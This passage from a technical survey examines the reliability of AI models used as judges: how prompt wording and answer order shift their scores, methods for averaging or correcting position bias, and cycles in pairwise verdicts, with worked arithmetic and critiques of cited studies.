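C_V also does not show whether a new wording has made the judge more lenient, because it measures how tightly scores sort the answers. If the new wording raised every score by one point, and the scale had room for it, the same answers would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero. The fitted thresholds would show the shift, but Choi and colleagues do not compare them across judges, because judges use different parts of the scale.

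A second statistic, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. When this share is under 0.7, Choi and colleagues conclude that the model itself is not fit to judge. Zhu objects that the share, like KR-20, also depends on how much the scored answers differ. Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes/no question of whether a reply was understandable. On naturalness, the same judges' marginal reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 on a three-point scale to 0.91–0.95 on a five-point scale, which would not happen if the low values came from a fault in the judges themselves.

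The study suggests reducing high C_V by defining the criteria in more detail and asking the judge to reason before scoring. Detailed definitions often lowered C_V. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, they cut it from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding reasoning cut it to 0.01. But for GPT-4o-mini, adding reasoning to the detailed prompt raised C_V on all five dialogue criteria. More detailed definitions can also change the criteria, which makes the new scores not comparable with the old ones.

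### Changing the layout

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers and the score descriptions fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. The baseline prompt listed the descriptions from 1 to 5 and included no reference answer. The variants listed the descriptions in descending or random order, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with its score.

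Five judges scored answers from four datasets at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed from the baseline on the largest dataset, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
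| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 36 |

When changing the order or labels altered a score, the average shift was 1.1 to 1.2 points, so most of these shifts were to a neighbouring score.

Some of the scores would probably have changed even if the same prompt had been run again, but the study did not run the baseline prompt a second time to measure this. Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts five times at a temperature close to 0, with different judges and tasks, and found 90% overlap between the scores. That much noise would account for a good part of GPT-4o's 17%, but not of Qwen3-8B's 46%.

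Li and colleagues measured accuracy by correlation with human scores on two datasets and with GPT-4.1's scores on the other two. Accuracy changed much less than the individual scores did. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 at baseline and between 0.563 and 0.595 under the four changes to order or labels.

The study recommends using a stronger judge, trying an unconventional layout such as descending order or letter grades, and adding a full-mark reference answer. The evidence for unconventional layouts is weak because the gains in correlation were small and varied by judge. For example, Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o but made DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models less accurate in most cases. The paper also advises against random order, although random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench among the four changes of order or labels.

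There is a better case for adding a full-mark reference answer, which gave accuracy at or near the best on both datasets with human scores. Some of the many changed scores in the last column must therefore be corrections. But a team that adds a reference answer should not compare its new scores with its old ones. When the reference answer was labelled with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score.

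### Separating wording from noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) includes the missing baseline, which is how often a judge agrees with itself on identical prompts. The study tested 25 judges, some of them models from 2026, on 880 items across four tasks. Each judge evaluated each item twice under each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the baseline rate minus the judge's rate of agreement across the two wordings.

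The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same vendor, only the losses for rating coherence and checking facts were clearly above 2 points, which the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful loss.

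More than half of the loss on coherence came from the width of the scale. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. The loss also varied widely between judges. On the full scale, Llama 3 8B lost 33.2 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2.

A low cost does not always mean that a judge is stable. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence score on 63.0% of identical repeats and 62.8% of reworded ones, which looks like almost no sensitivity to wording. The reason is in the arithmetic. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, the expected cost is

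½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)².

Suppose a judge chooses answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. Two of its verdicts agree 52% of the time when the wording is the same and 48% when it differs, so rewording lowers agreement by only 4 points. If the judge always gave its more likely verdict, it would choose A every time under one wording and never under the other, and agreement would fall by 100 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude a judge from a task's average if it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on that task.

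By the same arithmetic, lowering the temperature can make a judge depend more on wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 pairs of answers with 48 wordings, both answer orders and four repeats. They split the probability that two calls disagree into parts due to wording, answer order and call-to-call noise. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the noise part fell from 35.4 percentage points to 0.6, but the wording part rose from 1.1 to 5.4. The wording part rose less for a second judge, Gemma4-31B, and both results held on new items and new wordings.

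An analysis that didn't correct for chance would have missed the rise, because the uncorrected effect of wording was 5.5 points at both temperatures. With only four calls for each wording in each answer order, chance alone makes the wordings look different. In another comparison, a Qwen judge looked more sensitive to wording than a Gemma judge before the correction and less sensitive after it.

### Why studies disagree about how much wording matters

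Rewording the instructions changes anywhere from almost none to nearly half of all scores, according to published estimates. Some of this variation comes from differences already described, such as the width of the scale, the temperature and whether the researchers subtracted repeat noise. The size of the edit matters too, since replacing five words is a milder test than rewriting the whole prompt.

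The other main reason is that researchers summarise the effect differently. If a new wording raises 20 of 100 scores by a point and lowers another 20 by a point, the average stays the same even though 40% of the scores have changed. Similarly, if rewording corrects ten wrong verdicts and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed.

Subasic and colleagues found this pattern with five judges and five wordings of each prompt. Agreement between scores, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings), was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.40 across wordings. They cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines for human annotators lowered kappa only from 0.81 to 0.72. Yet on the three datasets with public human scores, switching from the default wording to the best one raised the judges'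 correlation with those scores by at most 0.02.

Rewording the instructions can also shift judges' scores in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel in the average. In Messing's safety data, wording had little effect overall but affected the judges differently, so a wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient. A team that uses only one judge gets that judge's full shift. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), however, compared three prompting strategies and found that the prompt contributed little variance relative to other sources, even counting its interaction with the model.

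Stable scores don't always mean stable rankings, or the reverse. Subasic and colleagues had a single judge score four models under five wordings. When the judge rated one set of dialogues from 1 to 10, the models stayed in the same order under every wording, although this type of rating had one of the lowest kappas in the study, 0.28. When the judge scored the correctness of factual answers, kappa averaged 0.47, but 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings. Rankings depend on the gaps between models as well as on the judge, and nearly tied models will swap positions after a small shift in scores.

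Even the majority verdict from many calls to an AI judge can depend on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten questions, the majority verdict changed on several of them.

Score changes that cancel out may do no harm to a benchmark average over thousands of answers, but they matter to a pupil near a pass mark, who gains nothing when another pupil's score goes up.

### Averaging over several wordings

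If equivalent wordings raise or lower scores at random, averaging over them removes part of the error, just as averaging repeated calls reduces call-to-call noise. On the three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues found that averaging five wordings gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. They did not compare this with five calls under one wording, so part of the gain may come from asking five times.

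They got higher correlations, up to 0.63, by keeping only the answers for which more than half of the wordings produced the same score. But on scales with more than two points, only 59% of answers met that condition, and these were probably easier to score. A team that has to score every answer can't use this method alone.

Using five wordings also costs five times as much as using one. Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict which answers need more than one wording, and calculate that it cuts the calls per answer from five to about two. But their calculation applies the success rate for stable answers to all answers. On scales with more than two points, the default wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time, so the same error rates imply about three calls.

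Averaging cannot correct an error that every wording shares, and voting is not always better than a single call. Feng and colleagues took a vote over four calls, using two wordings, each in both answer orders, and counted a tie as no decision. This was less accurate than a single call on one set of 120 new items.

Averaging scores across wordings can also blend different standards. Suppose that with one wording, the judge passes any response that a reader can work out, and with another, it passes only those that are easy to read. A correct response that takes effort to follow passes with the first and fails with the second. Its average of 0.5 looks like uncertainty, even though the judge gave a definite verdict each time. Adding more wordings would make the 0.5 more precise without separating the two standards.

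To tell these cases apart, a team can look at the answers whose scores change. If they have nothing obvious in common, averaging the scores is reasonable. If one wording consistently produces lower scores for a recognisable type of answer, such as correct but clumsy ones, the team should decide which standard it wants, write that into the rubric and check the result against reference labels.

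## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

When an AI judge compares two answers, their order in the prompt can change its verdict. The usual test for this position bias is to swap the answers and ask again. The result is easy to misread because some verdicts would change even if the judge were asked again with the answers in the same order.

### A model of position bias

Let d be the quality of the first answer minus the quality of the second, as the judge sees it. A simple model adds a constant b for the effect of order:

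log [P(first wins) / P(second wins)] = d + b.

A positive b favours the first answer, a negative b favours the second, and b = 0 means that order has no effect.

When b = 0.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time, and an answer that is better by 2 wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. The table also gives the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped, assuming the judge's two verdicts are independent.

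| Quality gap | Better answer wins when first (b = 0.5) | Better answer wins when second (b = 0.5) | Flip rate under a swap, b = 0.5 | Flip rate under a swap, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 42% | 39% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 23% | 21% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 4% | 4% |

(In the first row the answers are equal, so "better" means either one.)

When two answers are equally good, the verdict flips between the two orders half the time even with no order bias (b = 0), because each verdict is in effect a coin toss. Adding the bias raises the rate only to 53%. A high flip rate may therefore just mean that the answers are close in quality.

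The direction of the flips is more informative. When a swap changes the winner, the judge has picked the same position twice. An unbiased judge picks the first position twice about as often as it picks the second position twice. Under the model, the ratio of these two counts is e^(2b), whatever the quality gap, so

b = ½ ln(F / S),

where F is the number of pairs in which the first position won both times and S is the number in which the second did. With b = 0.5, about 73% of flips favour the first position.

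Order biases in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average. If b is 0.5 on coding questions and −0.5 on an equal number of similar writing questions, the first answer wins half the time overall and F equals S, even though order affects every comparison. An auditor therefore has to check the direction of the bias separately for each type of task. As with rewording, the auditor also needs the flip rate on identical repeats as a baseline.

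### Evidence from earlier judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then had three judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. An unbiased judge would also have flipped often on answers this similar, but not mostly in one direction. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.9.

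Claude-v1's apparent position bias was partly a preference for a name. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 29%. A swap test that always calls the first answer "Assistant A" can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

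Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 evaluations. The study first appeared in 2024, so its judges are of that time or older. It uses three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of identical calls that return the judge's most common choice.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
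- **Preference fairness** runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first position, to 1, if it always picks the second. A value of 0 means that neither position gains overall.

The first measure distinguishes bias from random variation. The more capable judges mostly repeated their choices on identical calls, even at temperature 1, so random variation could not explain why their choices changed when the answers were swapped. Shi and colleagues also found that a single judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. The length of the answers and prompts had little effect on consistency.

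The quality gap between the answers mattered far more. This fits the model, in which a large d outweighs any moderate b, but Shi and colleagues measured the gap in a way that exaggerates the relationship. They defined it as how far a system's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 0.5, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge changes its winner on 40% of pairs, the highest possible win rate is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the gap can't exceed 0.3. Because inconsistency itself reduces the measured gap, some correlation would appear even if true quality had no effect.

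### Judges of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent test is by Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine providers on the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026. The judges ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, to GPT-5.4 and others from early 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0, using one pairwise prompt and suppressing the models' built-in reasoning where possible. For 17 of the judges, they also repeated each comparison three to five times in both orders, with caching turned off.

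Position bias here is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, which is 0 if the first answer wins half the time. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Neither a judge's maker nor its release date was a good predictor of its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, compared with 0.008 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had high repeat reliability (0.992 and 0.988) but also a large bias (0.192 and 0.125). A team that tested only repetition would have ranked them as the most reliable of the 17 judges.

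The bias values need caution, though. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs after a swap. Even if every change had favoured the first answer, the first answer would have won about 59% of the time, which is a bias of 0.09 rather than 0.192. The 18.9% and 0.192 figures come from separate runs, and ties may explain the rest of the difference. If a tie counts as a comparison that the first answer did not win, a fair judge that declares many ties will also get a high value.

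The finding about Qwen does not depend on that measure. Qwen's verdicts hardly ever changed on identical repeats but changed on nearly one pair in five after a swap, so order must have caused most of the changes. The cause is less clear for MiniMax M2.7. Its flip rate under a swap was 18.1%, but its self-consistency score implies that about 11% of identical repeats also disagreed, so noise could account for more than half of its flips. Although its bias was only 0.020, the high flip rate may therefore not mean that it has strong biases that cancel out.

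Soumik (2026), in a different study with the same short title, *Judging the Judges*, found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and called the problem negligible in current models. But the test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass by noticing that the two texts were the same. Zheng and colleagues found that even the judges of 2023 always declared a tie between identical answers, although they were consistent on only 24% to 65% of similar ones. The test therefore reveals little about how a judge chooses between different answers of similar quality.

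### Judges that favour the second answer

Much of the early work found that judges prefer the first answer, but the bias can also favor the second. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three judges compare summaries in both orders at temperature 0. The first two columns of figures count the pairs in which the judge picked the same position twice. The third applies the formula above to those counts, and the last gives the order effect from the study's statistical model, converted to the scale used here.

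| Judge | First position twice | Second position twice | b from the counts | b from the study's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

The estimates agree well for the first two judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they show only that the effect is very large, because the "first" column contains a single pair, which makes the ratio imprecise. DeepSeek's effect was too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

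These results don't carry over to other settings. When GPT-4o-mini compared good answers to general questions for Yagubyan, the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on chatbot answers. The tasks and prompts differed, and two summaries of the same article may often be close in quality, which makes it easier for order to affect the verdict. Because b measures a scoring policy on one kind of material, a team can't assume that a model's published position bias applies to its own prompt.

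### Random order

Picking the order at random for each pair is the remedy that needs the fewest calls, only one per comparison. On average, it gives neither system an advantage. With b = 0.5, two equally good systems will each win about half of a long series of comparisons.

In a short series of comparisons, one system may come first more often by chance. If it comes first in 60 of 100 comparisons, its expected win rate is 52.4% instead of 50%. Putting each system first in exactly half the comparisons avoids this without requiring more of them.

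Tests of judges also need to vary the order of the answers. One common way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomised the order for this reason.

Random order leaves each individual verdict as biased as before, so it suits a leaderboard better than a filter on training data.

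### Judging both orders and calling disagreement a tie

Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won in both orders. This rule makes individual verdicts more reliable than a single call in random order does. For the pair with a gap of 2 and b = 0.5, a judge called once in random order picks the worse answer 13% of the time. Under the two-order rule, the better answer wins 76% of the time, the worse one wins 1.4% of the time, and 23% of verdicts are ties.

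The rule gives the same average win rate as random order. If a tie counts as half a win, the better answer's expected score is 0.76 plus half of 0.23, or about 0.87, which is also its chance of winning a single call in random order. The second call reduces wrong winners and noise.

Judging each pair in both orders also doubles the cost, and the resulting ties are ambiguous. The answers may be equally good, the judge may have been inconsistent, or a strong order bias may have outweighed a real difference. With an order effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, an answer that was better by 2 would win in both orders only about 6% of the time. Nearly all the other comparisons would be ties, and a report that listed only wins and ties would make the systems look evenly matched.

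Soumik tested this rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and statistically uncertain. The swap doesn't account for all of the combined gains, since asking for reasoning in a single call raised agreement by 7.3 points for Claude. The scoring also counted a tie as correct whenever the human label was a tie, which favours a rule that produces more ties.

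### Averaging probabilities

Recording only the winner of each call discards how strongly the judge favored it. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so the two-order rule declares a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 67.5%, so A wins.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared these two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The starting figures are low partly because a tie earned only half a point, but averaging did pick the right winner for many of the pairs that the other method had left as ties.

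On RewardBench, forcing a winner when the judge was unsure raised the mean squared error of the verdicts from 0.240 to 0.265, because it turned some ties into confident mistakes. Keeping the average as a number, instead of rounding it to a winner, gave the same accuracy as the forced verdicts and a lower error of 0.222.

This method needs two calls and access to the probabilities of the judge's output tokens, which most providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not supply. It also doesn't fully remove the order effect. In the model, the average of the two probabilities always favours the better answer, but a large b pulls it towards 50%. With a gap of 2, the better answer should win 88% of the time. Averaging gives 87% when b is 0.5 but only 63% when b is 3, so a strongly biased judge will seem to have much weaker preferences than an unbiased one.

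### Estimating the order effect

If the judge's probabilities are available, two calls are enough to estimate the position bias b and subtract it. The log-odds that answer A wins are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, so half their sum is d and half their difference is b. A single call with A first gives only d + b, which could be high because A is better or because the judge favors the first answer.

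With plain verdicts, the estimate has to come from many pairs. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give every answer (or every system) a quality score and every judge its own b, and fit them all at once. They tested the method with 21 judges and over 410,000 judgments in both orders.

Not every pair has to appear in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that the first answer wins are

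(q_A − q_B + b) + (q_B − q_C + b) + (q_C − q_A + b) = 3b.

The qualities cancel, leaving only the order effect. This also works for a group of three in any other order, after adjusting the signs. It fails if each new system always appears second against the same baseline, because those comparisons never form a loop. The baseline could then be winning because it is good or because it comes first, and more comparisons of the same kind won't show which.

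Cai and colleagues tried the method on a set of comparisons in which only 5% had the answer order swapped. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while the one that estimated b remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Estimating b can therefore make data collected mostly in one order usable without rerunning every comparison.

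The benefit of including b depends on the size of the bias. On the summaries judged by GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues' model gave held-out judgments a probability about 14% higher with b than without it.

The main weakness of this remedy is that it assumes each judge has a single b. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias can change between tasks. If it does, one overall estimate may be close to zero and correct nothing. Estimating a separate b for each type of task would fix this but requires more data. The estimate from loops also assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single scale of quality, and position bias can produce cycles that seem to contradict that assumption.

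None of these methods corrects an error that the judge makes every time, and neither does averaging over wordings. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict does not reliably reduce position bias. Wang and colleagues found that it made severe position bias more common, although Soumik's results suggest that it can improve the judge's agreement with people.

### Lists of more than two answers

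A judge can also pick the best of several answers, or rank them all, in one call. The model covers this case by giving each position its own effect. If three answers are equally good and the first position has an advantage of 0.5 over the other two, the first answer wins 45% of the time and the others about 27% each.

Flip rates on lists are not comparable with those on pairs, because chance alone causes more flips on lists. An unbiased judge choosing between two equal answers picks the same winner in both orders half the time. With three equal answers in three orders, it picks the same winner in all three only one time in nine.

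Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since seven answers have 5,040 possible orders. Shi and colleagues instead used as many orders as there were answers, so that each answer appeared once in every position. For three answers, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. This balances the positions but not the relative order, since A comes before B in two of the three orders. If reading A first makes B look worse, that effect can look like a difference in quality. Their fairness measure for lists also combines all positions after the first, so it can't distinguish a preference for the middle answer from a preference for the last.

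Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank answers in two ways. In one, it gave the ranked list directly. In the other, it first compared every pair within the same response, and those comparisons could also be used as the verdicts. The direct list showed the most position bias and the pairwise comparisons showed the least. But on MT-Bench lists of six answers, the direct list agreed with human preferences on 86.8% of pairs, compared with 80.8% for the pairwise comparisons. A team that can make several calls may do better to request the direct list in several orders and average the ranks than to choose the method with the least position bias.

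## Do a judge's choices between pairs fit a single ranking?

Pairwise verdicts fit a single ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If C beats A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all of them.

Many benchmarks don't check for cycles, because they compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank the models by their win rates against it. Suppose A beats B on 60% of questions, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. With A as the baseline, C wins 60% and B wins 40%, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the baseline, the ranking is A, B, C, and with C as the baseline, it is B, C, A. Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another, although the verdicts are the same in all three rankings.

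The choice of baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle. If A beats B on 55% of questions, A beats C on 70% and B beats C on 75%, the order A, B, C agrees with the majority in each pair. But a leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against C puts B above A.

### How cycles arise

If a judge picks a winner in each pair among three answers, there are eight possible sets of choices, and two of them are cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). A judge that picked each winner at random would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples and look transitive in the rest, so cycle rates should be compared with 25% rather than 100%.

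Noisy verdicts on close answers produce cycles for the same reason. If p, q and r are the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the probability of a cycle is

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r.

A judge's choices can form cycles even when a single scale of quality sets the odds of every verdict. Under the log-odds model used earlier for answer order, with no order effect, three equally good answers form a cycle 25% of the time. The rate falls to 13% if each answer is better than the next by 1 log-odds unit, and to 3% if each gap is 2 units.

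Position bias can create a cycle even when the judge's choices contain no random noise. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce one if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Judging each pair in both orders and recording disagreements as ties would remove the cycle, but the verdicts would be no more informative.

Cycles can also arise when an answer's strengths count differently from pair to pair. Suppose three answers rank as follows:

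| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that picks the answer that is better on more criteria can choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with criteria in place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for it in benchmark results by comparing each pair of models on three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and preferring the model that was better on at least two. It found widespread cycles, but it counted a subject as cyclic if any combination of three metrics produced one.

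A judge that scored each criterion and added the scores with fixed weights could not produce a cycle, because the totals could always be ranked. Under the majority rule, a narrow win on a criterion counts as much as a wide one, so the weight of a one-point difference varies from pair to pair.

An auditor can partly separate these causes. Averaging many calls removes most cycles due to noise, and averaging both answer orders reduces those due to position. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did both in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, moral dilemmas, cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). They used repeated calls, four wordings and both orders. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires, for example, that if A beats B 70% of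 the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A beats C at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking with independent noise always satisfy this condition.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise could explain, and they remained even with fixed wording and order. A statistical model that draws each verdict from one of several rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

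The result may not carry over to AI judges because the items compared were not answers to be graded. Violations were not always common. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities, 5.7% of triples broke the condition. Even when a model's choices suggest several rankings, the model may not be using several sets of criteria. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks more like unreliable knowledge than a change of criteria.

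### Cycles in AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of cycles in AI judges' choices. It used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now long out of date. Each compared every pair in both orders at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

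One study measured how often judges' choices formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) on four chosen triples of models. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the models were clearly different and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of how similar the models were, which is close to the rate expected from coin flips. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons.

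Counting cycles doesn't show how far a judge's choices are from fitting a ranking. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, a 49% chance that A beats C counts as a violation, just as 0% does. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the inconsistency. They predicted each of the three win probabilities from the other two, assuming that log-odds add up, and averaged the distance between the predicted and observed values. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this deviation rose from 0.112 for clearly different models to 0.143 for similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout.

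Averaging over instructions removed the cycles, but some win rates still differed from what the others predicted. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Those two figures predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. Deviations of this size were enough to reorder the leaderboard. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, any two of the resulting rankings put only 61% of models in the same position on average. This measure is strict, since two neighbours trading places changes two positions.

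Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one chosen at random, cut GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences mostly followed position, so averaging the two orders left many probabilities near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Position bias was not the only cause of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, since some involved only comparisons in which the same answer won in both orders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

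Newer judges have not always had lower cycle rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

### Fitting one score per model

The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. This is the earlier log-odds model without the order effect, with a score θ_i for each model i:

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

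A fitting procedure then finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted chances of winning, so the procedure sets the sum of the scores to zero. Leaderboards often rescale the scores to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning.

If the verdicts include ties, the Davidson model adds the term ν√(e^θ_i e^θ_j) to the denominator of the Bradley-Terry win probability. The probability of a tie is this term divided by the new denominator. With ν = 1, two equally good models tie a third of the time.

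Both models return scores even when they fit the verdicts badly. For the cycle in which each model beats the next on 60% of questions, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Three equally good models would get the same result. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) warn in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* that forcing cyclic preferences into one score per model can distort a ranking. They propose rewording each prompt several times and discarding the versions whose verdicts contain too many cycles. A team that does this should check the discarded versions, because cycles are most common where answers are close, and the remaining prompts may be the ones that are easy to judge.

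To avoid depending on one baseline, Xu and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. After correction for answer length, the round robin raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.950 to 0.964. It also raised Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, from 0.821 to 0.863.

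Twenty models make 190 pairs, so this change in tau means that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. Correcting for length made a much larger difference, since without it the round robin got 30 pairs wrong and AlpacaEval got 35. Some of the round robin's gain may have come from extra data, because each model took part in 19 comparisons per instruction instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by matching a new model against opponents of similar strength. This scheme needs about five opponents for a leaderboard of 20 and performed almost as well as the full tournament.

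### Are cycles concentrated in a few documents?

Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that a low average cycle rate hides a few documents on which the judge's verdicts are chaotic. In their study, four AI judges compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents on four criteria. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one.

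These two facts can both hold because eight summaries make 56 triples, so many documents will contain a cycle even if cycles are rare. If each triple had the same independent chance x of being a cycle, the share of documents with at least one would be 1 − (1 − x)^56. The table compares this share with the one Gupta and Kumar observed.

| Judge | Triples that are cycles | Documents expected to have one | Documents that had one |
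|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% |

Llama's cycles were spread about as evenly as expected by chance, and GPT-4o-mini's small difference from chance means little with only 30 documents. Mistral's cycles were clearly concentrated, and Qwen's probably were too.

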